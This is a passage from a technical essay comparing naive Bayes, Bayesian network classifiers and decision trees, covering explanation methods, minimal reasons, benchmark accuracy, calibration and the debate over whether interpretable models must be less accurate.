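The last two rows come from *semi-naive Bayes*, Kononenko's remedy for double counting. When two values of different attributes depend on each other, the program gives them a joint entry. In place of

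[P(class | V₁) / P(class)] × [P(class | V₂) / P(class)]

it uses P(class | V₁, V₂) / P(class). As with TAN's links, each estimate then rests on fewer cases. Kononenko, in *Semi-Naive Bayesian Classifier*, balances the two concerns with a rule that joins a pair if

1 − 1/(4ε²N) ≥ 0.5

where N is the number of training cases with both values. The other quantity, ε, is the average difference, over the classes, between the probability estimated from the pair and the one obtained by treating the values as independent. The rule amounts to requiring at least 1/(2ε²) cases, so a large distortion justifies a joint entry even when the data are sparse.

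For low income and low education, ε is about 0.14, so 27 applicants would be enough, and the loan example has 540. Semi-naive Bayes would therefore replace the two entries with one worth log₂(360/180) = 1.00 bit in log-odds, which is the correct value. In Kononenko's tests on medical records, the program joined about 32 pairs of values for thyroid disease and 18 for rheumatology. It joined hardly any in two cancer data sets, whose attributes the specialists already considered independent.

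### Chains of influence in a network

A given attribute value always contributes the same number of bits in naive Bayes, but in a general Bayesian network its effect can depend on what else is known, and it may affect the class prediction through unobserved variables.

*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, by Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, includes a small lung cancer network that can show how this works. Pollution and smoking each have an arrow to cancer, and cancer has arrows to an X-ray result and to shortness of breath. Under the network's probability tables, 30% of patients smoke, 10% are exposed to high pollution, and about 1.2% have cancer.

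Evidence about a cause changes the probability of its effects, in the direction of the arrows. Learning that a patient smokes raises the probability of cancer from 1.2% to 3.2%, which in turn raises the probability of a positive X-ray from 20.8% to 22.2%. Evidence about an effect also changes the probability of its causes, against the direction of the arrows. A positive X-ray raises the probability of cancer to 5.0%, and so raises the probability that the patient smokes from 30% to 32%. If the doctor already knows whether the patient has cancer, the X-ray gives no further information about smoking.

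Two causes of the same effect behave the opposite way. Pollution and smoking are independent in this network, so learning that a patient smokes leaves the probability of high pollution at 10%. But if the doctor knows that the patient has cancer, the probability of high pollution is 25%, which falls to 16% if the patient smokes and rises to 69% if not. Smoking explains the cancer well enough that the doctor has less reason to suspect pollution. This is called *explaining away*, and because of it, a table of evidence about pollution cannot list a fixed number of bits for "smoker".

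Explaining a network's conclusion therefore involves deciding which findings mattered and how their influence reached it. Suermondt and Cooper, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, describe INSITE, an early program that does this. It starts from the change the findings cause in a variable's probabilities, then identifies which findings support that change, which conflict with it and which has the most influence. It does the same for the arrows and chains that carry the influence. Its main output is a display of the network, with text made by inserting the names of variables and their values into stock fragments.

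Suermondt and Cooper designed INSITE for users who are surprised by a conclusion. A doctor may have misjudged the combined effect of many findings, may not see how a finding relates to the diagnosis, or may disagree with the people who built the network. A list of influential findings might clear up the first problem, but the other two require the chain that links the findings to the diagnosis.

Babakov and colleagues use a more recent method based on *factor arguments*. A factor argument is a set of connected steps that leads from the observed facts, through the probability tables linking them, to the variable in question. The method ranks arguments by how strongly each one affects the final probability. It keeps two chains of steps separate if their effects are independent and combines them if they are not.

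Their example shows why some facts need to be combined in one argument. A patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis. In the network, tuberculosis and lung cancer both have arrows to a variable called "tuberculosis or cancer", which has an arrow to the X-ray. In the method's text, the abnormal X-ray first makes "tuberculosis or cancer" strongly more likely. This, together with the absence of tuberculosis, then makes lung cancer strongly more likely. On its own, the absence of tuberculosis would seem irrelevant to cancer. It matters only because the X-ray has shown that something is probably wrong.

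The text is much easier to follow than the underlying tables, but less exact. "Strongly more likely" could describe a rise to 30% or to 90%, and showing only the strongest arguments leaves out weaker ones that may support the opposite conclusion. User tests of both methods have examined whether readers understand such explanations.

A Bayesian network can also be written as a list of if-then rules, like the paths of a tree, but the list can be very long. Unless a program finds a way to shorten it, the list needs a rule for every combination of values in the class's Markov blanket, so each added attribute multiplies the number of rules. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 rules, and adding an attribute with three values raises that to 3,072. The same addition increases a naive Bayes table from twenty entries to twenty-three.

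### Decision diagrams and the cost of minimal reasons

Many of those rules lead to the same decision, so a program can merge them. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, do this by compiling the classifier into an *ordered decision diagram*. The diagram works like a decision tree that tests features in a fixed order, except that two branches merge when the remaining feature values would lead to the same decisions in both. It classifies every case as the original network does, but without the probabilities, and a program can search it for minimal reasons.

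One of their examples is a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions. Converting its probabilities to log-odds gives the entries below. Each applicant's total starts at −1.22 bits because the prior probability of admission is 30%. The classifier admits applicants whose final total is at least zero.

| Attribute | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | +3.26 | −4.49 |
| First-time applicant | +1.81 | −1.42 |
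| Passed the entrance exam | +1.42 | −0.50 |
| Good enough grades | +3.14 | −4.89 |

An applicant who answers yes to all four questions is admitted with a total of 8.40 bits. Work experience and grades are a minimal reason, because if the other two answers were no, the total would still be 3.26 bits, which is enough for admission. A second minimal reason is work experience, first application and exam, and a third is first application, exam and grades. All three are correct, so the university has to choose which one to give.

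By the same arithmetic, for the loan applicant with low income and low education, naive Bayes needs both facts to guarantee "default", since high education would have reversed the decision. The tree needs only low income, and so does the network with an arrow from income to education. A minimal reason can therefore be logically correct and still include an attribute that has no bearing on the actual outcome, if the model gives that attribute too much weight.

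Minimal reasons can also be long. Shih and colleagues compiled a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from sixteen votes. The resulting diagram has 630 nodes, which is small compared with the 65,536 possible voting records. But for one Republican the decision has 30 minimal reasons, and even the shortest involve nine votes, because they must guarantee the decision for every combination of the other seven, however implausible. A reason can be shorter if it only has to hold when the member's other yes votes are changed to noes. Three yes votes are then enough, for example those on physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime.

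In the worst case, the diagram for a naive Bayes classifier with n yes-or-no attributes can grow in proportion to 2^(n/2). Shih and colleagues prove that compiling such a classifier is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Their proof uses the known hard problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They build a classifier whose evidence entries are those numbers, so that a total of exactly zero corresponds to an equal division. Counting the positive cases in a finished diagram is quick and would show whether such a division exists, so a fast way to compile would also be a fast way to solve the problem.

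A program can find one minimal reason for naive Bayes without a diagram, however. Because the entries add up, the worst case for an omitted attribute is the value with the least favorable entry. The program calculates how much more each attribute's actual value contributes than that worst case, then drops attributes, starting with the smallest difference, for as long as the decision holds. With two classes, this finds a shortest reason, and most of the computation is sorting a list. For the applicant with four yeses, it drops the exam and then the first application, leaving work experience and grades.

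One minimal reason for a decision tree's output takes little time to compute, but Izza and colleagues note that finding the smallest is NP-hard. On this narrow measure, naive Bayes is therefore easier to explain than the supposedly more readable tree, although even the shortest reason for a naive Bayes decision may be too long to be of much use.

General networks are the hardest case, particularly when they contain unobserved variables. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, compile networks of any structure and with any number of classes into logical circuits. Once a circuit is in the right form, a program can compute a formula containing all the minimal reasons for a decision, in time proportional to the circuit's size. Producing that circuit still takes exponential time in the worst case, but their method solved 492 of 554 test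 problems within four hours each, compared with 166 for the best earlier method. On one problem with 22 yes-or-no attributes (4,194,304 possible cases), it cut the time from nearly seven hours to 30 seconds and produced a circuit with 2,453 nodes.

Zhang and Darwiche also show what a doctor could learn from such a circuit. In their example, a network diagnoses a patient with type 2 of a disease from high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate. High blood pressure and either one of the other two results are enough to guarantee the diagnosis. The doctor can also ask why the diagnosis was not type 0. One answer is that it would have been type 0 if the patient's heart rate had been low and blood pressure normal. The network contains two unobserved conditions that link the disease to these measurements, but neither appears in the reasons. The doctor therefore learns exactly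 which results settle the diagnosis, but would need a chain of influence to see how they do so.

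## Accuracy of the two families on the same data

In the loan example, the decision tree was two percentage points more accurate than naive Bayes, but the example's numbers were invented to show double counting. On real data, each method is more accurate on some data sets, and their average accuracies are close.

### Benchmarks from the 1990s

Singh and Provan (1995), in *A Comparison of Induction Algorithms for Selective and non-Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, tested a program that selects useful attributes and then learns a Bayesian network from them. The networks were significantly more accurate than naive Bayes on almost all the data sets. Heckerman reports that they had about the same error overall as C4.5, a decision tree learner, on complete data sets from the widely used public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI).

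Friedman and colleagues compared naive Bayes, TAN and C4.5 on 25 data sets, 23 of them from UCI. They removed cases with missing values, sorted numerical attributes into ranges, and gave every program the same training cases. For the smaller data sets they used *five-fold cross-validation*, which splits the cases into five parts and tests each part with a classifier learned from the other four. An earlier version of the study, Friedman and Goldszmidt's *Building Classifiers using Bayesian Networks* (1996), lists scores for 22 of the data sets. Grouping them by the number of cases available for training gives these average accuracies:

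| Data sets | Naive Bayes | C4.5 | TAN (smoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 300 cases | 83.6% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| 10 with 435 to 1,066 cases | 81.4% | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| 5 with more than 1,500 cases | 86.7% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| All 22 | 83.3% | 84.5% | 86.2% |

Naive Bayes was ahead of C4.5 on ten data sets and behind on eleven, with one tie, so these scores give no reason to prefer naive Bayes for accuracy. TAN was ahead of C4.5 on 14 of the 22, but if the two were equally good, TAN would still win at least that many about one time in seven. Two of the data sets, "diabetes" and "pima", also appear to be the same 768 records under different names, so the results aren't all independent. C4.5 won on one of these and TAN on the other. But TAN's wins were larger, which is modest evidence in its favor. It led by at least five points on five data sets, and C4.5 did so on only one, a set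 of chess endgames.

In *Comparing Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Cheng and Greiner (1999) looked at how much the extra links help by running four kinds of network classifier on eight UCI data sets, most of them fairly large. One kind, the *augmented network*, is like TAN but allows any acyclic pattern of links among the attributes. Another, the *general network*, treats the class as an ordinary variable, and the program then deletes everything outside the class's Markov blanket.

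| Data set | Training cases | Naive Bayes | TAN | Augmented network | General network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 32,561 | 84.2% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% |
| Nursery | 8,640 | 90.3% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 89.7% |
| Mushroom | 5,416 | 95.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Chess | 2,130 | 87.3% | 92.5% | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| DNA | 2,000 | 94.3% | 93.6% | 88.3% | 79.1% |
| Car | 1,728* | 86.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.1% |
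| Flare | 1,066* | 80.1% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Vote | 435* | 89.9% | 94.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

*Total cases, with five-fold cross-validation.

TAN beat naive Bayes on every data set except DNA. Allowing more links than TAN does had mixed results. On the car data, the general network dropped so many weak links that it became naive Bayes with an attribute missing, and it was eight points less accurate than TAN. On the mushroom data, it reached 99.3% accuracy with only five of the 22 attributes.

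Cheng and Greiner did not run a decision tree, but they listed 99.53% as the best published score they knew of for the chess data. C4.5 has the same score in Friedman and Goldszmidt's table. None of Cheng and Greiner's networks came within three points of it.

### Small samples and interactions

For two classes and twenty yes-or-no attributes, naive Bayes has only 41 probabilities to estimate, while TAN has 79. Each estimate in naive Bayes draws on all the training cases of a class. A tree divides its cases at every question, so if it starts with 1,000 cases and each question splits them evenly, only about one case is left on each branch after ten questions. Pruning avoids such small leaves, but the tree then doesn't use attributes it hasn't already tested.

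Trees have an advantage when attributes *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on another, because a tree can treat an attribute differently on each branch. On the chess data in Friedman and Goldszmidt's table, models that can represent more interactions are more accurate: naive Bayes reaches 87.2%, TAN 92.3%, an unrestricted network 95.6% and C4.5 99.5%.

Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between *bias* and *variance*. Bias is error that remains however many training cases there are, because the model cannot represent the truth. Variance is error caused by chance features of the particular training sample. Naive Bayes scores 68% instead of 70% on the loan data even with exact probabilities, and that shortfall is bias. When a few unusual applicants cause the tree to start with education, the resulting error is variance.

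Variance can matter more than bias when only the chosen class counts. Suppose an applicant's true probability of default is 60%, and a method's estimates average 60% over many samples, with a standard deviation of ten points. If the estimates follow a bell curve, they fall below 50% and give the wrong class in about 16% of samples. A method whose estimates average 55%, with a standard deviation of two points, is biased toward the wrong class but picks it in fewer than 1% of samples. Friedman and colleagues credit this explanation of naive Bayes's success to another Friedman, the statistician Jerome Friedman. But once bias pushes the average estimate to the wrong side of 50%, low variance makes the classifier wrong almost every time, as naive Bayes is for loan applicants with low income and high education.

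The size groups in the table above fit this account, since naive Bayes leads C4.5 on the smallest data sets and trails it by four points on the largest. But large and small data sets differ in other ways too, so a *learning curve*, which plots accuracy on one problem as the number of training cases grows, is better evidence. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (Langley and Sage, 1994) shows such curves for six UCI problems. By the end of the curves, C4.5 was much more accurate than naive Bayes on chess endgames, whereas naive Bayes was better on breast cancer. A version of naive Bayes that leaves out redundant attributes closed much of the gap on chess but remained slightly less accurate than C4.5, so double counting explains a good part of naive Bayes's deficit there, but not all of it.

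Provan and Singh (1996), in *Data Mining and Model Simplicity*, found an effect of sample size within a single data set of 1,270 cases of acute abdominal pain, with 169 attributes and 19 possible diagnoses. Naive Bayes was right for 60.6% of the test cases and a Bayesian network for 57.2%, although many of the attributes are fairly strongly correlated, which ought to hurt naive Bayes. The difference is small given how much the scores varied between test runs. They also cite an earlier comparison on this problem in which naive Bayes beat a decision tree.

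Provan and Singh also looked at only the cases with a definite diagnosis. Two of the 19 diagnoses made up almost 67% of these cases. For those two, a network restricted to about a tenth of the attributes was right about 89% of the time, significantly more often than any other method they tried. For the other 17 diagnoses, each with at most 7% of the cases, the naive classifiers did better because the network had too few examples to fill its larger tables.

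Provan and Singh generated 2,000 cases at a time from networks with 13 attributes to check that dependencies matter when data are plentiful. With strong dependencies, a learned network scored 83.7% and naive Bayes 65.3%. With weak dependencies the gap was 15 points, and with none the two scored the same. So naive Bayes is not robust to correlation in general. It does well on the abdominal pain data because the alternatives need more cases than the hospital records contain.

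Both families do poorly on some interactions between attributes. Suppose there are at least three attributes, and a case is positive when an odd number of them are "yes". No single attribute helps predict the class, so no first question gives a greedy tree program any information gain. Friedman and colleagues ran a greedy network search on such data. No single link improved the score, so the search stopped at naive Bayes, which classified poorly, although a network with enough links could represent the rule exactly.

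### Why a richer network can lose to naive Bayes

General networks are flexible, and flexibility alone would explain some overfitting. Friedman and colleagues identify another problem, which lies in the way programs score a network. The usual score rewards a network for giving the training data a high probability. For each case, the logarithm of that probability has two parts:

log P(class, attributes) = log P(class | attributes) + log P(attributes)

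Only the class term affects predictions, but the attribute term is usually far larger. If 35 yes-or-no attributes behaved like coin tosses, the attribute term would be 35 bits per case, while the class term would be only about 4.2 bits even with random guessing among 19 classes. A search can therefore improve the total by describing the attributes better, even if the network it finds predicts the class worse. Scoring the class term alone would fix this, but the program could then no longer fill in the probability tables by counting, and would need a slow search for the best probabilities for every candidate network.

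In Friedman and colleagues' tests, unrestricted networks were significantly better than naive Bayes on six data sets and significantly worse on six others. The networks did badly only on data sets with more than 15 attributes, which fits the researchers' explanation.

Madden (2009), in *On the Classification Performance of TAN and General Bayesian Networks*, found that much of the problem arose because Friedman and colleagues had smoothed the probabilities in TAN but not in the unrestricted networks. Without smoothing, any combination of values absent from the training data gets a probability of zero, such as an overcast sky on an unsuitable morning in the weather table. Madden applied the same smoothing to every classifier on 26 data sets and repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times. The better of two general network methods then beat naive Bayes significantly on 11 data sets and lost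 on one, and it roughly matched TAN. Replacing only the zeros with tiny positive numbers gave similar results.

Friedman and Goldszmidt's own scores support this. Without smoothing, TAN averages 81.6%, almost the same as the unrestricted networks' 81.5%. On the soybean data, unsmoothed TAN scores 58%, and smoothing raises that to 92%. The unrestricted network scores about 59% there, which Friedman and colleagues attribute to its tiny Markov blanket. But TAN uses every attribute and did just as badly without smoothing, so the blanket may not have been the main cause.

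### Bad probabilities, correct classes

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among applicants given an 80% chance of default, about 80% default. A classifier can be accurate without being calibrated, because the class it chooses depends only on which probability is highest.

Double counting is the main reason naive Bayes is poorly calibrated. Suppose the bank in the loan example leaves out education but records income three times, as gross salary, net salary and income tax. All three are low for the same people. Low income doubles the odds of default, but naive Bayes doubles them once for each copy and estimates a probability of 8/9, or 89%. With ten copies, it would estimate 99.9%. The true probability is 67% however many copies there are. Naive Bayes still predicts the more likely outcome, "default" for low incomes and "repay" for high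 ones, so its accuracy stays at 70%, the best possible.

The error matters when the bank uses the probability itself. If it rejects only applicants whose risk exceeds 80%, it should accept everyone in this example, but three copies of income are enough to make it reject everyone with a low income. Provan and Singh cite a consistent result by Domingos and Pazzani, in which modeling the dependencies improved the probability estimates but not the classification.

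Decision trees also have a calibration problem. A leaf's probability is normally the share of its training cases in each class, and the tree-building program selects questions that make those shares extreme. If a leaf contains only three applicants and all of them defaulted, the tree puts the risk at 100%. But if the true risk were 67%, all three would default about 30% of the time. This error comes from having too few cases, so smoothing or larger leaves reduce it. Neither those changes nor more data would correct naive Bayes's overconfidence.

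### Network classifiers against random forests

Single trees are no longer the usual standard for accuracy. A *random forest* grows many trees, each from a different random sample of the cases and with a random choice of attributes at each split, and predicts the class that most of the trees predict. Combining the trees removes much of the variance of a single tree, but the reader can no longer trace a prediction along one short path.

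Petitjean and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate parameter estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, compared random forests with TAN and with a network in which each attribute can have several other attributes as parents. The forest was generally more accurate when the networks used ordinary smoothing, but with hierarchical smoothing both networks, even TAN, beat the forest more often than they lost to it.

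Hierarchical smoothing makes better use of sparse data. Suppose a network must estimate the share of low education among low-income defaulters in the countryside, but only three training cases fit. Hierarchical smoothing pulls the estimate toward the share among all low-income defaulters, which is itself pulled toward the share among all defaulters, whereas the original TAN pulls the estimate toward the share among all applicants. With hierarchical smoothing, the network can have more links without relying so heavily on table entries based on few cases.

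This method needs a complicated sampling procedure. *Efficient Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Network Classifiers using Hierarchical Linear Smoothing* (Cooper, Webb and Schmidt, 2025) replaces that procedure with a form of regression that approximates the same effect. The new version is orders of magnitude faster than the original and can be more accurate. It also remains competitive with random forests on categorical data.

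Petitjean and colleagues gave the random forest the same data as the Bayesian networks, with numerical attributes already sorted into ranges. This removes one of the forest's strengths, because it can normally choose its own cut-off points. They say explicitly that they are not proposing Bayesian networks as a replacement for random forests. Gradient-boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, and neural networks pretrained for tables are now stronger competitors than random forests. A draw with random forests does not show how far a Bayesian network classifier would lag behind these stronger methods. A single tree probably lags further, because forests exist largely to repair the instability of single trees.

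### What the test scores leave out

Bayesian networks handle missing values well because they can use the links between attributes to compensate for, say, a missing income, but the preparation of benchmark data removes this difficulty. Friedman and colleagues deleted every case with a missing value. Heckerman noted in 1996 that no study had compared Bayesian networks with other methods for handling missing data. Sorting numbers into ranges beforehand may also have lowered C4.5's accuracy, for the same reason as with the forest.

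The quality of the class labels can matter more than the choice of classifier. In the abdominal pain data, 375 of the 1,270 diagnoses were only the best available guess. When Provan and Singh used only the definite diagnoses, the accuracy of naive Bayes rose from 60.6% to 67.8%. The gap between naive Bayes and the full network was never more than about five points.

A program's settings also affect its accuracy. Cheng and Greiner's program adds a link if the dependency exceeds a threshold, and its default threshold produced the general network that scored 79.1% on the DNA data. When they chose the threshold using a held-out third of the training cases, the same method scored 96.0%. That gain of almost 17 points is twice the largest difference between C4.5 and TAN in Friedman and Goldszmidt's table. Tuning one program and leaving the other at its defaults could therefore make either family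 look better.

These benchmarks also didn't test whether people could understand the models. In recognizing the 26 letters of the alphabet, C4.5 scored 77.7% and TAN scored 85.9%, but these scores don't depend on whether C4.5's tree had fifty leaves or several thousand, or on whether anyone could follow TAN's tables.

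## Whether a readable model must be less accurate

Limiting a tree to at most eight leaves constrains the search for an accurate classifier, and many people expect this to reduce accuracy. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes this as a trade-off that lenders face. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes, is easy to interpret but may predict less well than random forests and boosted trees.

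### When a restriction costs accuracy

The basic argument needs no data. Let F be all the classifiers a program may choose from, and let S be the readable ones among them. Every member of S also belongs to F, so

lowest error in S ≥ lowest error in F

But the two sides can be equal. In the loan example, the best tree with two leaves is right for 70% of applicants, and no classifier of any size does better, so limiting the tree to two leaves does not reduce accuracy.

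The inequality also compares the best classifier in each set, but a program that works from a sample may not find either one. A larger set makes overfitting easier, which is why a pruned tree can do better on new cases even though it comes from a smaller set.

*Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives three conditions under which more complex models can be more accurate: the true relationship must be complex, the data must cover the possible values of each variable well, and there must be enough data to support a complex model.

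A readable model can also have the wrong form for the problem. Suppose incomes and debts are spread evenly and independently over the same range, and applicants default exactly when their debt exceeds their income. The boundary between the classes is then a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate in steps because it tests one attribute at a time. If the tree divides income into equal bands and uses a separate debt cut-off in each, a tree with L leaves misclassifies 1/(2L) of applicants.

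| Leaves | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 4 | 87.5% |
| 8 | 93.8% |
| 16 | 96.9% |
| 50 | 99.0% |

A bank that insists on a small tree loses accuracy here. The loss comes from requiring a tree rather than from requiring a readable model, since the rule "default if debt exceeds income" is shorter than any of these trees and always right.

### The DARPA diagram

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated the trade-off in a call for proposals on explainable AI. Its diagram places model types along a slope, with neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the readable end. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, objects that the diagram is not based on data and that its axes have no units. Rudin also asks whether it would be fair to conclude that interpretable models are less accurate by comparing CART,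 a tree method from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018.

Similar diagrams have nevertheless spread. The 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* includes a "tentative" version inspired by earlier ones, although its text says that more complex models are not inherently more accurate.

Even with better data on accuracy, the diagram's interpretability axis would remain a problem. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) find little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. They also ask whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable, a difference the diagram would hide by placing a tree with five leaves and a tree with five thousand at the same point.

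### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument mainly concerns structured data, that is, tables whose attributes have a clear meaning, such as income or the number of past arrests. On such data, according to Rudin, logistic regression or a short list of rules often performs about as well as boosted trees, random forests and deep neural networks if the data are properly prepared. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major lead in tasks such as recognizing images.

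Rudin also argues that a readable model helps people improve the data. An analyst who can see that a model relies on an implausible attribute may find a mistake in the records, correct it and train the model again. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text trouble tickets and accounting data on cables from as far back as the 1890s. When the data was left unchanged, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, and the most accurate predictors were sparse models, which use few attributes.

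The grid project is a good reason to use a readable model while preparing data. It is weaker evidence for using one afterward, because the team could have trained a complex model on the corrected records. An accuracy gap of up to 1% might then remain, and whether that matters depends on how serious an error would be.

Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. A rule-learning program called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

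- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- more than three prior offenses

On records from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. But Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning algorithm. The rules therefore matched an expert-made score, not necessarily the best model that a program could learn. However, Rudin also cites other studies in which many learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting reoffending. Such records may contain too little information for a complex model to predict better than a simple one.

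Older benchmark results are similar. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of potentially much more complex ones on the UCI data sets. The remaining difference can still matter. Suppose predictive power means the reduction in error compared with always guessing the most common class, and a complex model cuts the error from 40% to 10%. A simple model with 90% of that gain would have an error of 13%, or three more mistakes per hundred cases than the complex model.

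### Many nearly equal models

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) describes it as almost magical that simple and accurate models exist for so many real data sets. One possible explanation is that most data sets have many good models. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose performance is within some tolerance of the best. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

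The loan example has a small Rashomon set. There are sixteen ways to assign "default" or "repay" to its four kinds of applicant. The best is right for 70% of applicants, and three others are right for at least 66%. Two of these four classifiers are trees with a single question, one about income and the other about education. The other two need three leaves.

With more attributes, the number of possible classifiers becomes enormous. Suppose one classifier in a million is simple enough to read, and ten million classifiers are nearly as accurate as the best. If accurate classifiers are as likely to be simple as any others, about ten of those ten million should be simple, and the chance that none is would be roughly 1 in 22,000.

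That "if" is the weak point, because even a huge Rashomon set can lack a small tree. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no attributes, all combinations are equally common, and a case is positive when an odd number of the answers are "yes". More than 10²³ different classifiers are right for at least 99% of cases, because a classifier can get any ten of the 1,024 combinations wrong. But although the rule is short in words, every tree that reaches 99% has more than 1,000 leaves, because a leaf whose path skips even one attribute is wrong for half the cases that reach it.

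The argument is more convincing when every accurate classifier has a simple counterpart that makes almost the same predictions. Noisy outcomes can help, because fine distinctions between cases then add little accuracy. The result also depends on the tolerance. At one percentage point, the Rashomon set in the loan example contains only the best classifier. Models with nearly equal accuracy on the training data may also differ on new cases.

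Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, searched for Rashomon sets in real data. They allowed at most five questions per path and gave each tree a score, where lower is better:

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

They set λ to 0.02, so an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by more than two percentage points. Their program found 528 trees within 0.01 of the best score on a data set about home-equity loans, and 27 on COMPAS records.

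All these trees were small, and the program compared each one with the best small tree. The counts therefore show that a bank would have many readable models to choose from, but not that any of them is as accurate as a random forest. The choice is still useful, because the bank could reject trees whose questions make no sense to its loan officers. But it would have to explain why it chose one tree over others that give different reasons for the same decision.

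### Optimal trees

Even when an accurate small tree exists, a greedy program may miss it. An *optimal tree* is the best tree within a given size limit. A program can find one by working out the fewest errors possible for a group of cases D with at most d more questions per path:

errors(D, d) = min { errors of a single leaf, min over questions q of [ errors(D_yes, d − 1) + errors(D_no, d − 1) ] }

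Here D_yes and D_no are the cases where the answer to question q is yes and no, respectively. The program can solve the two branches separately. It also stores each result, since the same group of cases recurs when the same questions are asked in a different order. Faster versions skip any branch that cannot lead to a better tree than the best one found so far.

This method can minimize errors directly, which greedy programs do poorly. In the weather example, always predicting "suitable" makes five errors. Splitting on wind still leaves five errors, although it gains 0.048 bits of information. A greedy program that counted only errors would score that split as no improvement, even if it made later splits more useful. Greedy programs therefore use entropy or Gini impurity instead.

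van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared the two approaches on 109 data sets with two classes each. Optimal trees were significantly more accurate on new cases when the program minimized errors than when it minimized entropy or Gini impurity, whereas greedy trees showed the opposite pattern. With the same limit on questions per path, the optimal trees were more accurate than greedy ones by 1.3 percentage points for three questions, 1.6 for four and 1.7 for five.

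Greedy trees without a size limit had the highest average accuracy, but they were only marginally better than optimal trees with at most five questions per path, and they were five times larger. Limiting the size of a single tree therefore reduced average accuracy very little. Earlier studies disagreed about optimal trees because some gave the greedy trees the same size limit, while others let them grow freely.

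The advantage at equal size is less certain when programs can choose their own cut-offs for numerical attributes. On 92 of the data sets, optimal trees then led by 1.2 points with three questions and 1.4 with four, but the differences were not statistically significant. Tuning tree size also matters, because optimal trees overfitted small samples when van der Linden and colleagues skipped it.

The researchers also generated data from known trees with up to eight leaves. With 1,000 or more training cases, optimal trees and unlimited greedy trees both reached 100% accuracy, but the optimal trees had eight leaves and the greedy trees had eleven. Greedy trees limited to four questions per path, one more than the true trees needed, stayed at 98% however many cases they had. When the researchers gave many of the training cases the wrong class, unlimited greedy trees became larger and less accurate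 than the limited ones.

The size limit did reduce accuracy when the true boundary was a sloping line, as in the example of debt and income. With little noise, unlimited greedy trees were more accurate than the optimal trees, but much larger. The result was similar on large real data sets. With 10,000 training cases from an electricity data set, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a greedy tree with more than a hundred. But as the number of cases grew, unlimited greedy trees kept improving and could overtake the small optimal trees, though they had up to tens of thousands of nodes on the largest samples.

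Optimal trees also take longer to find. With 100 possible questions and a limit of five per path, a full search may have to consider about 320 billion groups of cases. To shorten the search, Babbar and colleagues' method, SPLIT, first tries every combination of questions for the top two levels of the tree, assuming that a greedy program will complete the rest. It then replaces the greedy parts of the best tree with optimal ones.

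This shortcut works because greedy choices cause most of their harm near the top of the tree. In the near-optimal trees that Babbar and colleagues examined, the lower questions were more often the ones a greedy program would have picked. With the shortcut, computation for trees with five questions per path grows with roughly the cube of the number of possible questions, instead of the fifth power. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and an earlier optimal method took about 1,000, with similar results.

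Another approach keeps the greedy method but adjusts how it picks questions. In *Learning accurate and interpretable decision trees*, Balcan and Sharma (2024) use a formula that has two adjustable settings and includes entropy and Gini impurity as special cases. On a data set of wines, with at most five questions per path, their best settings gave an accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 92.6% for entropy and 89.1% for Gini impurity. But the data set has only 178 wines, and a fifth were reserved for testing, so a single test wine changes the score by almost three points. Balcan and Sharma also report the best of many settings, so some of the gain is probably luck.

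Babbar and colleagues tried this approach on the COMPAS records. It had an error of 31.6% with about ten leaves and took ten minutes for each choice of settings. SPLIT had an error of 31.9% with fewer than ten leaves and took about a second.

### Comparisons beyond trees

Like trees, *generalized additive models* (GAMs) are readable and compete with complex models. A GAM gives each attribute its own curve and adds up the contributions. Its explanation of a decision looks like the sum of evidence in naive Bayes, but the program fits all the contributions together. For the loan applicants, education would therefore contribute zero once the model accounted for income, which avoids the double counting.

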